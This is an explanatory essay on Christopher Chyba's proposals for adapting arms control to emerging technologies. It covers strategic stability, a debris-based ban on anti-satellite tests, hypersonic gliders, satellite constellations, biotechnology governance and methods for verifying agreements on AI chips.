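# Christopher Chyba's proposals for adapting arms control to emerging technologies

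## Who is Christopher Chyba, and what problem do his proposals address?

Christopher F. Chyba is a professor of astrophysical sciences and international affairs at Princeton University. He has written on arms control since the early 2000s, alongside scientific work on comets, planetary moons and the search for life beyond Earth. His proposals concern what rival nuclear powers should do about new technologies that could make nuclear war more likely, including hypersonic weapons, anti-satellite weapons, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI). He thinks states could limit a few of these through agreements that each side can verify, but will have to manage the rest by other means.

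He has worked on these questions both inside and outside government. During Bill Clinton's first term, he worked for the National Security Council and for the White House science office, formally the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Princeton University's profile *Christopher F. Chyba*. He later sat on Barack Obama's council of science advisers, where he co-chaired a working group on biodefence, and he returned to the science office's national security division from January 2023 to January 2025. He directed Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security from 2006 to 2016, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' profile *Christopher F. Chyba*. His policy work has involved biology from early on. Chyba's curriculum vitae (2020) lists contract work in 1995 and 1996 drafting a presidential directive on emerging infectious diseases, and a 2006 article on biotechnology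 as a challenge to arms control.

Chyba's most relevant writing came out of an American Academy of Arts & Sciences project that he co-chaired with Robert Legvold, a professor emeritus at Columbia University. The project sought a new framework to govern relations among the nine states with nuclear weapons. Its contributors consulted officials at the US State and Defense Departments, and its main product, according to the Academy's *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, was the Spring 2020 issue of the journal *Dædalus*, with fourteen essays. Chyba wrote one alone and two with Legvold. The solo essay is mostly analysis, with only a few paragraphs on remedies. The longer list of recommendations is in the joint conclusion, where some items record broad agreement among the contributors and others are ideas from individual essays that Chyba and Legvold endorse.

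### Deterrence and stability

Chyba and Legvold (2020), in *Conclusion*, estimate that one large warhead, of 750 kilotons, exploding a mile above Midtown Manhattan would kill more than 1.8 million people almost at once, not counting deaths from fires or fallout. They add that a missile from a submarine might arrive as little as six to ten minutes after launch. Missile defences can stop only a small number of such warheads, so nuclear powers rely on deterrence: they threaten retaliation so severe that no attack could be worth it. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive the enemy's opening attack, or first strike, to hit back. The surviving weapons are called the second-strike force, and a technology that puts their survival in doubt threatens the basis of deterrence.

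Specialists hope to preserve what they call strategic stability, though they disagree about what the term covers. In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, Chyba (2020) sets aside the broadest definitions, under which states feel no temptation to go to war at all, and uses the term for two narrower conditions together.

The first is crisis stability, a condition in which states do not escalate to nuclear use in a crisis, even after a conventional war has begun. It requires that no government choose to use nuclear weapons first, because each knows what would follow, and that errors such as a false alarm, a misread signal or a breakdown in command and control not lead to nuclear use. The second is arms race stability, which holds when rivals have reason to avoid cycles of action and reaction in building weapons. Such cycles cost money and can lead to deployments that make a first strike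 look attractive.

Chyba chose to include error in his definition of strategic stability. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies instead defines it as mutual deterrence in which rivals lack any rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. A world of well-deterred governments with unreliable warning systems might count as stable under that definition, but not under Chyba's. The difference matters because many of the dangers he describes begin with a mistake.

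### The lesson of multiple warheads

Chyba's clearest illustration is an old technology, the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV). During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union developed MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target.

An attacker might aim two warheads at each enemy silo to be fairly sure of destroying the missile inside. If that missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses more warheads than it destroys. If the missile carries six, as Chyba and Legvold report that the Russian SS-19 does, the attacker destroys six warheads with two. If the attacker's missiles also carry six each, one of them can target three silos and destroy eighteen warheads. In a crisis, each side therefore has a reason to fire before it loses its own missiles, which is the opposite of crisis stability. This assumes warheads accurate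 enough to destroy a hardened silo, so Chyba treats the combination of multiple warheads and improved accuracy as the historical case of a technology that favours striking first.

Similar missiles on American submarines are much less tempting targets, because an attacker cannot target a submarine it cannot find, however many warheads are on board. But Chyba adds that large numbers of warheads at sea, though protected from attack, may still make an adversary fear an overwhelming first strike.

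He concludes from this that the harm a technology does to stability depends partly on where a state deploys it and under what doctrine. He makes the same point with the aircraft carrier. The British navy introduced it in 1917 but long regarded it as a scout for the battleships, while the Japanese and American navies saw that it could change sea power, and built and used it accordingly. According to CSER's *Seminar with Christopher Chyba, Princeton University* (2023), the discussion at a 2023 seminar in Cambridge focused on assessing how and in what context states deploy a technology, as well as its intrinsic characteristics.

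If deployment matters, there is room for restraint even after an invention has spread. Governments that know how to build multiple warheads can still agree to keep them off vulnerable missiles. Washington and Moscow agreed to do this in START II, which they signed in 1993, but the treaty never entered into force. The example supports the claim that restraint is possible in principle, but it also shows that an agreement may not be enough in practice.

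### Arms control and the problem of checking

Chyba takes his definition of arms control from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. It is military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for, which is a different aim from disarmament. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for instance, restricted defences because a state that trusted its defences might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation.

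The definition also doesn't require a treaty. It includes politically binding agreements, which governments can make without ratification, and confidence-building measures such as notifications and data exchanges. Unilateral restraint, where a state limits itself without waiting for others to agree, is a related tool that can serve the same ends. When Chyba doubts that "formal arms control" can handle a technology, he is doubting one of several available tools.

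The doubt is usually about verification. In *A Verifiable Limited Test Ban for Anti-satellite Weapons*, Liemer and Chyba (2010) adopted a standard they credit to the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze. Verification is effective if a state can detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator its benefit. An agreement can therefore be worthwhile even if small breaches go unnoticed. The 2020 essay cites Nitze again. US policy has used a similar test. Gleason (2024), a space policy analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, writes that the official test requires timely detection of cheating that might alter the country's relative strategic position, but not foolproof monitoring.

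After detecting a possible violation, a government must still decide whether its rival has cheated and what to do about it. Monitoring is largely technical, but these decisions are political. Nitze's formula requires both, though the political part is easy to overlook. Gleason recounts that the United States raised concerns in May 2013 about Russian compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had eliminated a class of US and Russian missiles. It judged Russia in violation in July 2014 but did not leave the treaty until August 2019.

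### Three trends behind the 2020 essays

Chyba and Legvold trace the *Dædalus* issue to three worries. Nuclear relationships had grown more complex, as more states acquired more capable forces. Arms control between the United States and Russia was close to collapse. And emerging technologies, taken together, seemed likely to be destabilising.

One chain of reactions illustrates the complexity. The United States builds missile defences against North Korea. China and Russia suspect that the system will one day work against them, and China adjusts its forces. India watches China and makes its own preparations, which Pakistan sees as directed at itself. Legvold and Chyba (2020), in *Introduction*, point out that Washington and Moscow had fifty years of negotiation to learn how the other thought about nuclear weapons. No other pair of rivals has had a comparable opportunity.

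The trends also reinforce one another. Steven Miller, a Harvard security scholar who wrote the issue's lead essay, argued that strategic calculation about China underlay the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty, despite the immediate dispute over Russian cheating. The treaty bound only the United States and Russia, so neither could match the missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres that China was free to build. Chyba and Legvold accept his conclusion that two-party treaties are less and less suited to the present world, but they also doubt that treaties among many powers will replace them.

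The second worry has not eased since then. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes the United States, China and Russia as all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons. However, the White House said that a November 2026 meeting of the three countries' leaders would touch on nuclear limits, according to *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit* (Cook, 2026).

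### Eleven questions for a new technology

Chyba's solo essay addresses the third worry. He defines a "new" technology as one that no military has yet openly deployed on a significant scale, so most of its effects on stability are still to come. This excludes existing American defences against long-range missiles. He includes cyber weapons because states have used them but have not shown what they could do in a major war. The list is still long, ranging from lasers that blind satellites to quantum cryptography. Other authors had already gone through it item by item, so he instead offers a set of questions for judging any new technology, grouped along three axes.

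The first axis, pace and diffusion, has four questions about how fast a technology advances and spreads. One is whether it is a weapon or an enabling technology, a term Chyba borrows from the political scientist Michael Horowitz for something that is not itself a weapon but has broad military and intelligence uses. Chyba's standard example is AI. The others are whether the technology will spread quickly to the other major powers, whether rivals can see one another's progress, and whether it advances faster than diplomats can negotiate. The second axis, deterrence and defence, also has four questions. The first is whether an attack could do enough damage to provoke a nuclear reply. The second is whether the victim could tell who was responsible, because an attacker who expects to stay anonymous is harder to deter. A missile has a traceable launch point, but a cyberattack or an engineered disease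 may not. The third is whether a rival might mistake a lesser use, such as hacking a warning satellite to gather intelligence, for preparation for a first strike. The fourth is whether credible defences exist, and whether they would increase or reduce stability.

Chyba's last axis, crisis decision-making, has three questions. The first is whether the technology improves first-strike capability so much that an adversary would be tempted to launch early, or to retaliate with less deliberation. The second is whether it would give leaders less time to decide or make it harder for them to tell what is happening. Some technologies may do the reverse. Secure quantum communications, for example, could make it harder for an enemy to feed false warnings into a command system. The third question comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious failures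 are especially likely in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and too quickly for people to intervene.

The answers will sometimes conflict, and Chyba does not say how to weigh them against each other. He observes that missile defence might help deter North Korea, which has only a handful of long-range missiles, while convincing China that its second-strike force was in danger. He therefore wants each assessment tied to particular adversaries. He intends the questions to help governments choose more wisely and argue more effectively, at home and abroad, for "appropriate restraint, transparency, or control".

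Which of those three a state can hope for depends on the technology. At the end of the essay, Chyba identifies some systems that look open to formal limits that rivals could verify. They include classes of hypersonic vehicle, as well as satellites, whose numbers and orbits he considers highly verifiable. He sees mainly political obstacles to such limits. The major powers want conventional versions of the weapons, any treaty would probably have to bind more than two powers, and the US-Russian framework was failing as he wrote. Many other technologies, especially enabling ones, are poorly suited to arms control based on effective verification because they are used too widely for anyone to monitor credibly. He concludes that the major powers will have to find other ways to cope with these technologies, and he recommends frank exchanges with potential adversaries about how a crisis might turn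 nuclear and what could stop it.

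## Which weapons and satellites does he think states could limit verifiably?

Chyba has worked out only one verifiable limit in detail, a ban on destroying satellites in ways that leave long-lived debris. He and Ross Liemer proposed it in 2010. Chyba says much less about how limits would work for hypersonic vehicles and satellite constellations, the two candidates in the 2020 essay.

### Banning debris instead of weapons

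Anti-satellite weapons destroy, damage or disable satellites. In January 2007 China tested one on its own old weather satellite, Fengyun-1C, at an altitude of 864 km. Liemer and Chyba write that the collision produced more than 2,300 pieces of debris large enough to track and an estimated 150,000 pieces larger than a centimetre. Objects in orbit move so fast that a fragment of that size can destroy a satellite. The test roughly doubled the risk of a catastrophic collision in the crowded band between 800 and 900 km.

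They argue that a ban on possessing such weapons would fail Nitze's standard of effective verification. It would be hard to decide what to ban, since any manoeuvrable satellite can ram another. A ban on developing the necessary guidance systems might also cover the robotic craft that carry cargo to the International Space Station, and exceptions for such craft would be hard to police. A state could also launch a weapon that looked like an ordinary satellite and hide its purpose until it broke out of the agreement.

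Missile defences are a bigger problem because an interceptor built to hit a warhead in space may also be able to hit a satellite. Liemer and Chyba thought a state might convert an interceptor into an anti-satellite weapon by changing only its software, which no realistic inspection would reveal. A satellite can be the easier target, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026), because it follows a predictable path and the attacker can choose when to strike. As a rule of thumb, a missile can lift its payload straight up to about half its maximum range, so one with a range of 2,000 km could reach an altitude of about 1,000 km, well above Fengyun-1C's orbit. A country with missile defences may therefore have a stock of potential anti-satellite weapons, whatever it has promised.

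Liemer and Chyba instead propose that states agree not to intentionally destroy or damage any space system above a set altitude in a way that produces debris. The ban would apply whether they used a missile, an exploding satellite or a deliberate collision. A violation would leave a cloud of fragments, which the United States already has the radars and telescopes to track.

The proposal passes Nitze's test partly because it does not prohibit stockpiles. A hidden stockpile would be a militarily significant danger, but verifying compliance would not require finding it. If a state tested a weapon at high altitude, others would have time to respond before it used that weapon in war. The debris from an attack without a prior test would also prove a violation, but too late to deny the attacker the benefit.

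A violator might also claim that a collision was an accident. Liemer and Chyba reply that the launch site, the identity of the damaged satellite and the political situation would usually show whether this was true. Others would also be unlikely to believe that a harmless fly-by had gone wrong, because navigation errors are far more likely to cause a miss than a hit.

Liemer and Chyba say that the United States could verify compliance. But Silverstein (2023), in *Verifying Compliance*, argues that every party to an agreement must be able to check for itself, because trust between the parties is low. He found that only the United States can detect missile launches worldwide, and that no state has a comprehensive picture of objects in orbit. His objection is strongest for small states and small events. A cloud like the one from 2007 would be hard to miss, and Chyba notes in the 2020 essay that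 US military intelligence credits China and Russia with significant tracking abilities.

### Where to set the ceiling

The altitude limit had to be low enough to be useful but high enough for Washington to accept, which meant permitting existing American practice. US missile-defence tests took place at 230 km, and in February 2008 the United States shot down USA-193, a failed satellite about to fall to Earth, at 247 km. A limit of 250 or 300 km would permit both.

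From above, the constraints were the space station, which orbited at about 350 km, and the time that debris takes to fall. The atmosphere is extremely thin at these heights but still slows fragments down. Pieces too small to track from the ground, which satellites therefore cannot easily avoid, fall in about a year from 400 km but in about a month from 300 km. These estimates assume aluminium spheres, and the solar cycle can change them by a factor of two or three. Liemer and Chyba concluded that the ceiling should be within or near the range of 250 to 300 km, and left the exact figure to further study. Their examples show how quickly the problem worsens with height:

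| Altitude | Event | How long the debris lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 247 km | US destruction of USA-193, 2008 | 99 per cent expected to re-enter within a week |
| 525 km | US test against a research satellite, 1985 | Most fell within a decade, the last piece in 2004 |
| 864 km | Chinese test, 2007 | Mostly decades, in some cases centuries |

Liemer and Chyba point out in an endnote that debris does not stay at the height of the collision. About two days after the destruction of USA-193, half of the tracked fragments were in orbits that rose above 600 km, far above the space station. The fragments still dipped low enough on each orbit for the air to bring them down soon. A 300 km ceiling would therefore prevent long-lasting debris but would not keep all debris from travelling higher before it fell. They suggest adding a provision that asks states to minimise debris that travels much higher than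 the limit.

They considered and rejected a total test ban. China, Russia and the United States had already destroyed satellites or tested weapons for doing so, and a universal ban would lock in their advantage. Newer space powers might refuse to join. If the United States shot down a falling satellite, it would have to argue that it was not breaking the ban. It might also be hard to write a treaty that forbade anti-satellite tests but permitted the missile-defence tests that Washington and Beijing might consider essential. If even the limited ban proved unachievable, they would settle for protecting geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where debris effectively lasts forever.

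Others had considered dividing space by altitude before Liemer and Chyba. Brad Townsend writes in *Moving Beyond an ASAT Testing Ban* that Pentagon officials under Jimmy Carter preferred a ban on high-altitude tests to a complete one because it would let the United States develop its own low-altitude weapon. Townsend goes further than Liemer and Chyba, proposing to keep a test ban at all altitudes and add a ban on developing ground-launched weapons that can reach above a line somewhere between 600 and 2,000 km. He argues that most missile defences could not reach a high enough line, which would make them easier to distinguish from the banned weapons. The Space Review's *The case for a kinetic anti-satellite test ban* keeps the original range of 250 to 300 km but proposes a treaty between the United States and China alone.

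### What the ban would permit

Under the 2010 proposal, states could still research, build and stockpile anti-satellite weapons, and put them in orbit. They could fly close to one another's satellites, and jam or blind them, as long as they created no debris. They could also destroy their own satellites below the 300 km ceiling. A country that succeeded would probably be confident that it could also hit satellites in higher orbits, which move more slowly, if its missile could reach them.

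The ban would protect the orbital environment more than it would limit what armed forces could do. Liemer and Chyba compare it to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which stopped nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public fear of fallout helped make that treaty possible, and they hope that a narrow agreement on debris could likewise prepare the way for broader ones. But they admit that few people worry about space debris, and that it might take a disaster to change that.

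The ban proposed in 2010 would not have prohibited a Chinese test in October 2026 if, as sources told Reuters, the test left no debris field dangerous to other spacecraft (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*). China tried to intercept a missile launched from Earth with a projectile fired from a satellite, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). The US Air Force secretary said Washington was developing its own interceptors for use in space.

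### The US pledge of 2022

The closest any government has come to adopting the ban was twelve years later, in April 2022, when the United States committed itself "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent" anti-satellite missile tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). A direct-ascent weapon flies straight from the Earth to its target without first entering orbit. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites the previous November, creating at least 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 77/41, which called on all states to refrain from the same kind of test.

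Neither measure is a treaty, and their scope differs from that of the 2010 proposal. They have no altitude threshold, so they cover a test at 200 km, which Liemer and Chyba would allow. But Astronomy's *U.S. pledges not to destroy its own satellites with missile tests* makes clear that they do not cover one satellite destroying another, which Liemer and Chyba would prohibit above the threshold. They also apply only to tests, while the 2010 wording would cover an attack on another country's satellite as well. Like the 2010 proposal, the pledge does not ban weapons development, and the Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the pledge would not entirely prevent the United States from developing a direct-ascent weapon.

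The resolution passed by 155 votes to 9, but Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. These three, which did not join the pledge, are the only countries besides the United States to have shown that they can destroy a satellite with a direct-ascent missile. Thirty-seven other countries have made the pledge, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Their support may help to establish a norm, but most of them had no such tests to give up.

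China and Russia say they want something stronger, a treaty against placing weapons in space or using force against satellites. In October 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, said that voluntary rules had failed to stop the weaponisation of space, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *中国裁军大使呼吁防止外空军备竞赛和武器化* (2026). The United States had acknowledged having weapons in orbit a month earlier, as Arab News' *US acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026) reported, and China's own test came about ten days after he spoke. The proposed treaty would face the problems of definition that Liemer and Chyba had described. In 2009 its sponsors suggested postponing verification to reach consensus sooner, but Liemer and Chyba thought this was the wrong order.

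The American pledge still stood in October 2026, when the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* appeared, but it was insecure. Congress has never made it law, so any administration can drop it, and US diplomats did not include it in the seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space that they gave a UN working group in July 2026. *Golden Dome* suggests that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little that it values. The Russian and Chinese treaty would block American plans for interceptors in orbit, while the pledge restricts a kind of test that the United States has not conducted since 2008.

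### Hypersonic glide vehicles

Chyba thinks states could verify limits on hypersonic glide vehicles because testing is visible. A rocket boosts the vehicle into the upper atmosphere, from which it glides and manoeuvres to its target at more than five times the speed of sound. These weapons need flight tests, so Chyba expects the major powers to have a fair idea of one another's progress. He also thinks development is slow enough for diplomats to keep up.

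Observers could use the same evidence to check a limit on testing. They could learn less from it about how many vehicles a state had deployed, or whether those vehicles carried nuclear or conventional warheads, since designers can build them for either. Limits on deployed numbers or warhead type would probably require inspections and data exchanges. Chyba does not specify which classes of vehicle he would limit, or on what terms.

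Which classes of weapon matter depends on why they are dangerous. Many analysts worry about warning time. Joshua Pollack, the editor of *Nonproliferation Review*, wrote that the prospect of having less time to decide was encouraging the Chinese military to modify its nuclear posture, with discussion of higher alert and continual submarine patrols. Chyba asks whether gliders would reduce the time available. He cites the Chinese nuclear policy expert Li Bin, who calculated that a warhead from an American submarine needs only about fourteen minutes to travel 4,000 km. That is an average of about fourteen times the speed of sound. A glider at five times the speed of sound would take about forty minutes to go as far. Some gliders are much faster than that, but hypersonic speed alone doesn't make a glider faster than a ballistic missile, since ordinary ballistic warheads re-enter the atmosphere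 at up to 24 times the speed of sound. Chyba wants military analysts to work out when, if ever, gliders would arrive sooner than the missiles that submarines already carry.

He also cites the defence analyst Dean Wilkening, who explains the danger differently. Because gliders can manoeuvre, a country under attack may not know what they are aimed at until the last few minutes. China might see American gliders approaching and launch its nuclear forces for fear of losing them, even if the United States was aiming only at conventional targets. If Wilkening is right, a treaty limited to nuclear-armed gliders would leave much of the problem in place, because the conventional versions, which the major powers want to keep, would be dangerous too.

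Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, scholars with the US Air Force, argued in 2019 that a hypersonic treaty would probably be untenable because it would have to include more than two powers. Chyba thinks states could in principle overcome this and the other political obstacles, but he doesn't explain how, beyond citing another essay in the same issue of *Dædalus*.

### Satellites that track mobile missiles

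Chyba's remaining candidate is large constellations of satellites, which might be able to track mobile missiles. American warheads are reportedly accurate enough to land within a hundred metres of their targets, and at that distance a large one will destroy any silo. Russia and China have therefore put some of their missiles on trucks, which survive by moving. To follow those trucks, a rival would need almost continuous images of vast areas in all weathers, and AI to interpret them in close to real time. It could then target part of the second-strike force. Chyba thought this capability might be credible within about twenty years, though it would work against North Korea before it worked against Russia or China.

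He based that judgement on how quickly companies were filling low orbits. Planet Labs, with more than 300 small satellites, was already photographing the Earth's entire landmass every day at a resolution of three to five metres. Capella Space was launching radar satellites that it said would image every point on Earth hourly, in any weather and in finer detail. SpaceX planned 12,000 satellites for its Starlink internet service, and perhaps 42,000 eventually. He put the number of working satellites worldwide in August 2019 at about 2,100. Growth since then has supported his judgement, as Starlink alone had more than 8,000 satellites in orbit by late 2025, nearly four times that total.

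None of the constellations he described could track mobile missiles continuously, and he lists ways to defeat such tracking, including tunnels, decoys and jamming. But he argues that even an imperfect system would be destabilising if Russia or China feared it. They might jam or blind the satellites to protect their missiles, and Washington might take that as preparation for a nuclear attack. They might also decide to launch their missiles on warning of an attack, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. Decoys would be safer because they would make a first strike harder, but they would also make the real missiles harder to count for arms control.

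Chyba suggests that states could refrain from building satellite constellations large and capable enough to make mobile missiles vulnerable. He adds that limiting the total number of satellites would reduce the debris problem. The United States would have to give up some hope of destroying an enemy's missiles before launch, and so of limiting the damage from a nuclear war. He acknowledges that the political arguments against this are obvious, and says supporters of such restraint would have to persuade Congress and the public.

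He is right that outsiders can count satellites and plot their orbits, but a satellite's purpose is harder to establish. For example, independent observers had data on the path of Shiyan-33, the satellite that fired the Chinese interceptor in October 2026, and a commercial satellite had photographed it in August, according to *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America’s Top Commander* (Altman, 2026). Yet its role as a weapons platform became public only in December. Analysts then used features visible in images of the satellite to help identify it, so inspection from orbit can reveal something about purpose, though in this case it did so after the interceptor had been fired.

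A limit on the total number of satellites would also be a poor way to limit surveillance. Thousands of Starlink satellites carry internet traffic and, as Chyba notes, do no ground surveillance, while a few dozen radar satellites might matter a great deal. A limit on imaging satellites would be better targeted, but states would have to agree on what counts as one, and he and Liemer designed their 2010 proposal to avoid that kind of argument. They objected to a ban on anti-satellite weapons because they feared that a software change could turn a missile interceptor into a satellite killer without anyone noticing. Limits on satellites have a similar problem, since better AI on the ground could make an existing constellation much more useful for finding missiles without changing the number or orbits of its satellites.

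A cap is also hard to reconcile with Chyba's wish to make satellites less vulnerable to attack, since one way to do that is to spread the same work over many of them. The United States is moving towards larger numbers. According to AsiaOne, its air force secretary said in December 2026 that it was launching more than 200 satellites in three months, about half as many as in the whole previous decade.

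## Why does he think treaties cannot control AI and biotechnology, and what would he do instead?

States could check a limit on hypersonic gliders because gliders are weapons and their flight tests are visible. Limits on AI and biotechnology would be harder to check because hospitals, farms and software companies use the same tools that a weapons designer would, and a government can make a great deal of progress without outsiders noticing.

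An agreement about a weapon can name an object to count or ban, but one about machine learning or gene synthesis would have to cover a large part of the civilian economy or find a way to separate harmful uses from harmless ones. This is why Chyba's framework distinguishes weapons from enabling technologies. Rapid spread makes the problem worse. The cost of biotechnology was falling exponentially when he wrote in 2020, and he thought the commercial incentives so strong that formal arms control "seems fanciful". He thought rapid spread might have one benefit, which is to reduce the advantage of the country that first acquires a technology.

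For Chyba, a technology's visibility affects danger as well as verification. A country that develops missile defences has to test them where its rivals can watch. Without spies, those rivals may not learn of its advances in AI or cyber weapons until it uses them, and perhaps not even then. This makes them more likely to assume the worst, and they may adopt a posture in which they would use nuclear weapons more readily. Monitoring under New START helped reassure each side that the other had no secret advantage. A similar arrangement for AI would be desirable because advances can be kept secret, but that secrecy also makes it hard to set up.

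Negotiations may also be too slow. After several years of talks, an agreement on gliders might still be useful, but one on AI might be obsolete.

### The example of biotechnology

Chyba had made much of this argument about biology before the 2020 essay. In *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism*, Chyba and Greninger (2004) wrote that civilisation would have to "cope with, rather than shape, its biological future". In 2020 he again used "cope" for what the major powers must do about technologies that resist arms control.

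The 2004 paper compares biological weapons with nuclear ones. Anyone who wants a nuclear weapon and cannot steal the material must enrich uranium or produce plutonium. Both require industrial facilities, which International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can monitor. Even gas centrifuges, the enrichment method that spreads most easily, are beyond the capabilities of groups without state support.

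Biology has much weaker bottlenecks. In 2002 a team at the State University of New York reported that it had spent three years making infectious polio virus from chemicals anyone could buy. In 2003 a group in Maryland made a virus of comparable length in two weeks. In *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control* (2006), Chyba adds that automation was reducing the need for tacit knowledge, the practical experience that no manual conveys and that some experts consider a real barrier to building nuclear weapons.

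Some obstacles to biological attacks remained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some scientific training, but its 1993 anthrax attacks in Tokyo failed because it had a generally harmless vaccine strain and could not turn it into an effective spray. But a group that used a contagious disease might not need a sophisticated spray, because infected people would spread the disease.

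Chyba uses DNA synthesis to illustrate how much faster technology can move than treaty negotiations. Synthesis became more than 500 times faster between 1990 and 2000. Governments spent much of that decade negotiating a protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing and possessing biological weapons. They never agreed on one, and the United States left the talks in July 2001. Chyba acknowledges that the protocol was not meant to address the biotechnology revolution, so the comparison shows only how slow negotiation can be, not that faster science caused the talks to fail.

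The negotiators were responding to the illegal weapons programme that the Soviet Union had built after signing the convention. It employed tens of thousands of people and violated the treaty for two decades, which showed that large programmes were a problem as well as small laboratories. Chyba still values the convention because it sets a norm and can make governments more open with one another. He also thinks inspections could be useful at large production plants, although in 2006 he saw no realistic prospect of a verification protocol even for those.

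### What he proposed for biology

Chyba and Greninger recommend a "web of measures" and warn against rejecting a step just because it would not solve the whole problem. Chyba discusses many such steps in the 2006 article, but he supports some more than others.

Chyba endorses stronger confidence-building measures under the convention, especially declarations that governments make to one another, but he is most insistent about disease surveillance. With many contagious diseases, an infected passenger can fly to another continent before showing symptoms, so a country cannot protect itself by watching only its own hospitals. A bill before the US Congress would have authorised $35 million to help developing countries detect and respond to outbreaks. Versions of it had repeatedly failed to pass, which Chyba called an "extraordinary ongoing failure" of national security policy. Surveillance helps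 against natural epidemics as well as attacks, and it does not depend on finding hidden laboratories.

He and Greninger also proposed that the United States unilaterally restrain its secret research on defences against engineered diseases, which might look to other countries like an offensive programme. They wanted a permanent body to review classified work across the government, and a list of experiments that agencies could perform only with White House approval and congressional oversight.

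Chyba is more doubtful about international control of civilian research. John Steinbruner and colleagues at the University of Maryland had proposed a global authority to set rules for the most dangerous work on pathogens. Chyba and Greninger thought such schemes worth exploring, because terrorists are more likely to copy published methods than to make discoveries. But Chyba judged in 2006 that governments were unlikely to accept the Maryland proposal, at least before a major engineered pandemic. He thought that even a modest International Biotechnology Agency, which might help governments with their declarations and promote laboratory safety, could be politically unachievable.

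Other proposals relied on scientists and companies. He writes that codes of conduct could help researchers police themselves. He reports that a 2006 conference in Berkeley called for every DNA synthesis company to screen its orders for dangerous sequences, and notes that the software of the time could not recognise new hazards and raised many false alarms. The Harvard biologist George Church wanted to go further by licensing DNA synthesis machines, fitting them with electronic locators and programming them to refuse dangerous sequences.

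Chyba proposed a way to get Church's safeguards adopted without a treaty. J. F. Rischard of the World Bank had suggested that networks of governments, companies and campaigners could agree on norms quickly and then shame those who ignored them. Chyba thought a similar initiative, modelled on the UN's voluntary compact for corporate responsibility, could put pressure on the companies that made the machines. There were still only a few of these companies, so the supply of equipment was a bottleneck of sorts for biology.

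Much of this work concerned terrorists and individual "hackers", while the 2020 essay deals only with the major nuclear powers, so some of the earlier pessimism does not apply. A government can sign an agreement and risks losing its country if it provokes retaliation, whereas an apocalyptic cult may not care. But governments also have far more money and territory to hide a violation, as the Soviet Union did with its programme.

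### Could inspectors monitor AI?

In 2020 Chyba found it "hard to imagine any plausible monitoring and inspection regime" for a technology as widespread as AI. He made this point in only a few sentences and did not discuss a specific design for one.

Researchers have since produced several designs, most of which start from the chips. Large AI systems need thousands of specialised processors, which few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. In this respect, AI chip production is much closer to uranium enrichment than to work in a biology laboratory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could, for now, track every new AI chip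 from the factory to a monitored site.

Checking what the chips do is a separate task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods for overseeing projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The table combines these methods with those Koopmanschap and Barten examine.

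| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Chips that someone diverts from monitored sites | Chips already in unknown hands |
| Satellite images | Undeclared data centres above about 10 megawatts | Most smaller or well-hidden sites, and what any site is computing |
| Chip security features and network taps | False reports about the programs and data in use | Work on chips that inspectors don't know about |
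| Power sensors | Large amounts of computing that the owner has not reported | Small jobs within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Violations that involve many people | Projects with a few loyal staff |

Hidden data centres are the biggest weakness. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a twelve-metre container. A computer program for spotting data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that level. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the sites. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites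 with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips instead of searching for data centres. But many chips left the factory before anyone was tracking them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

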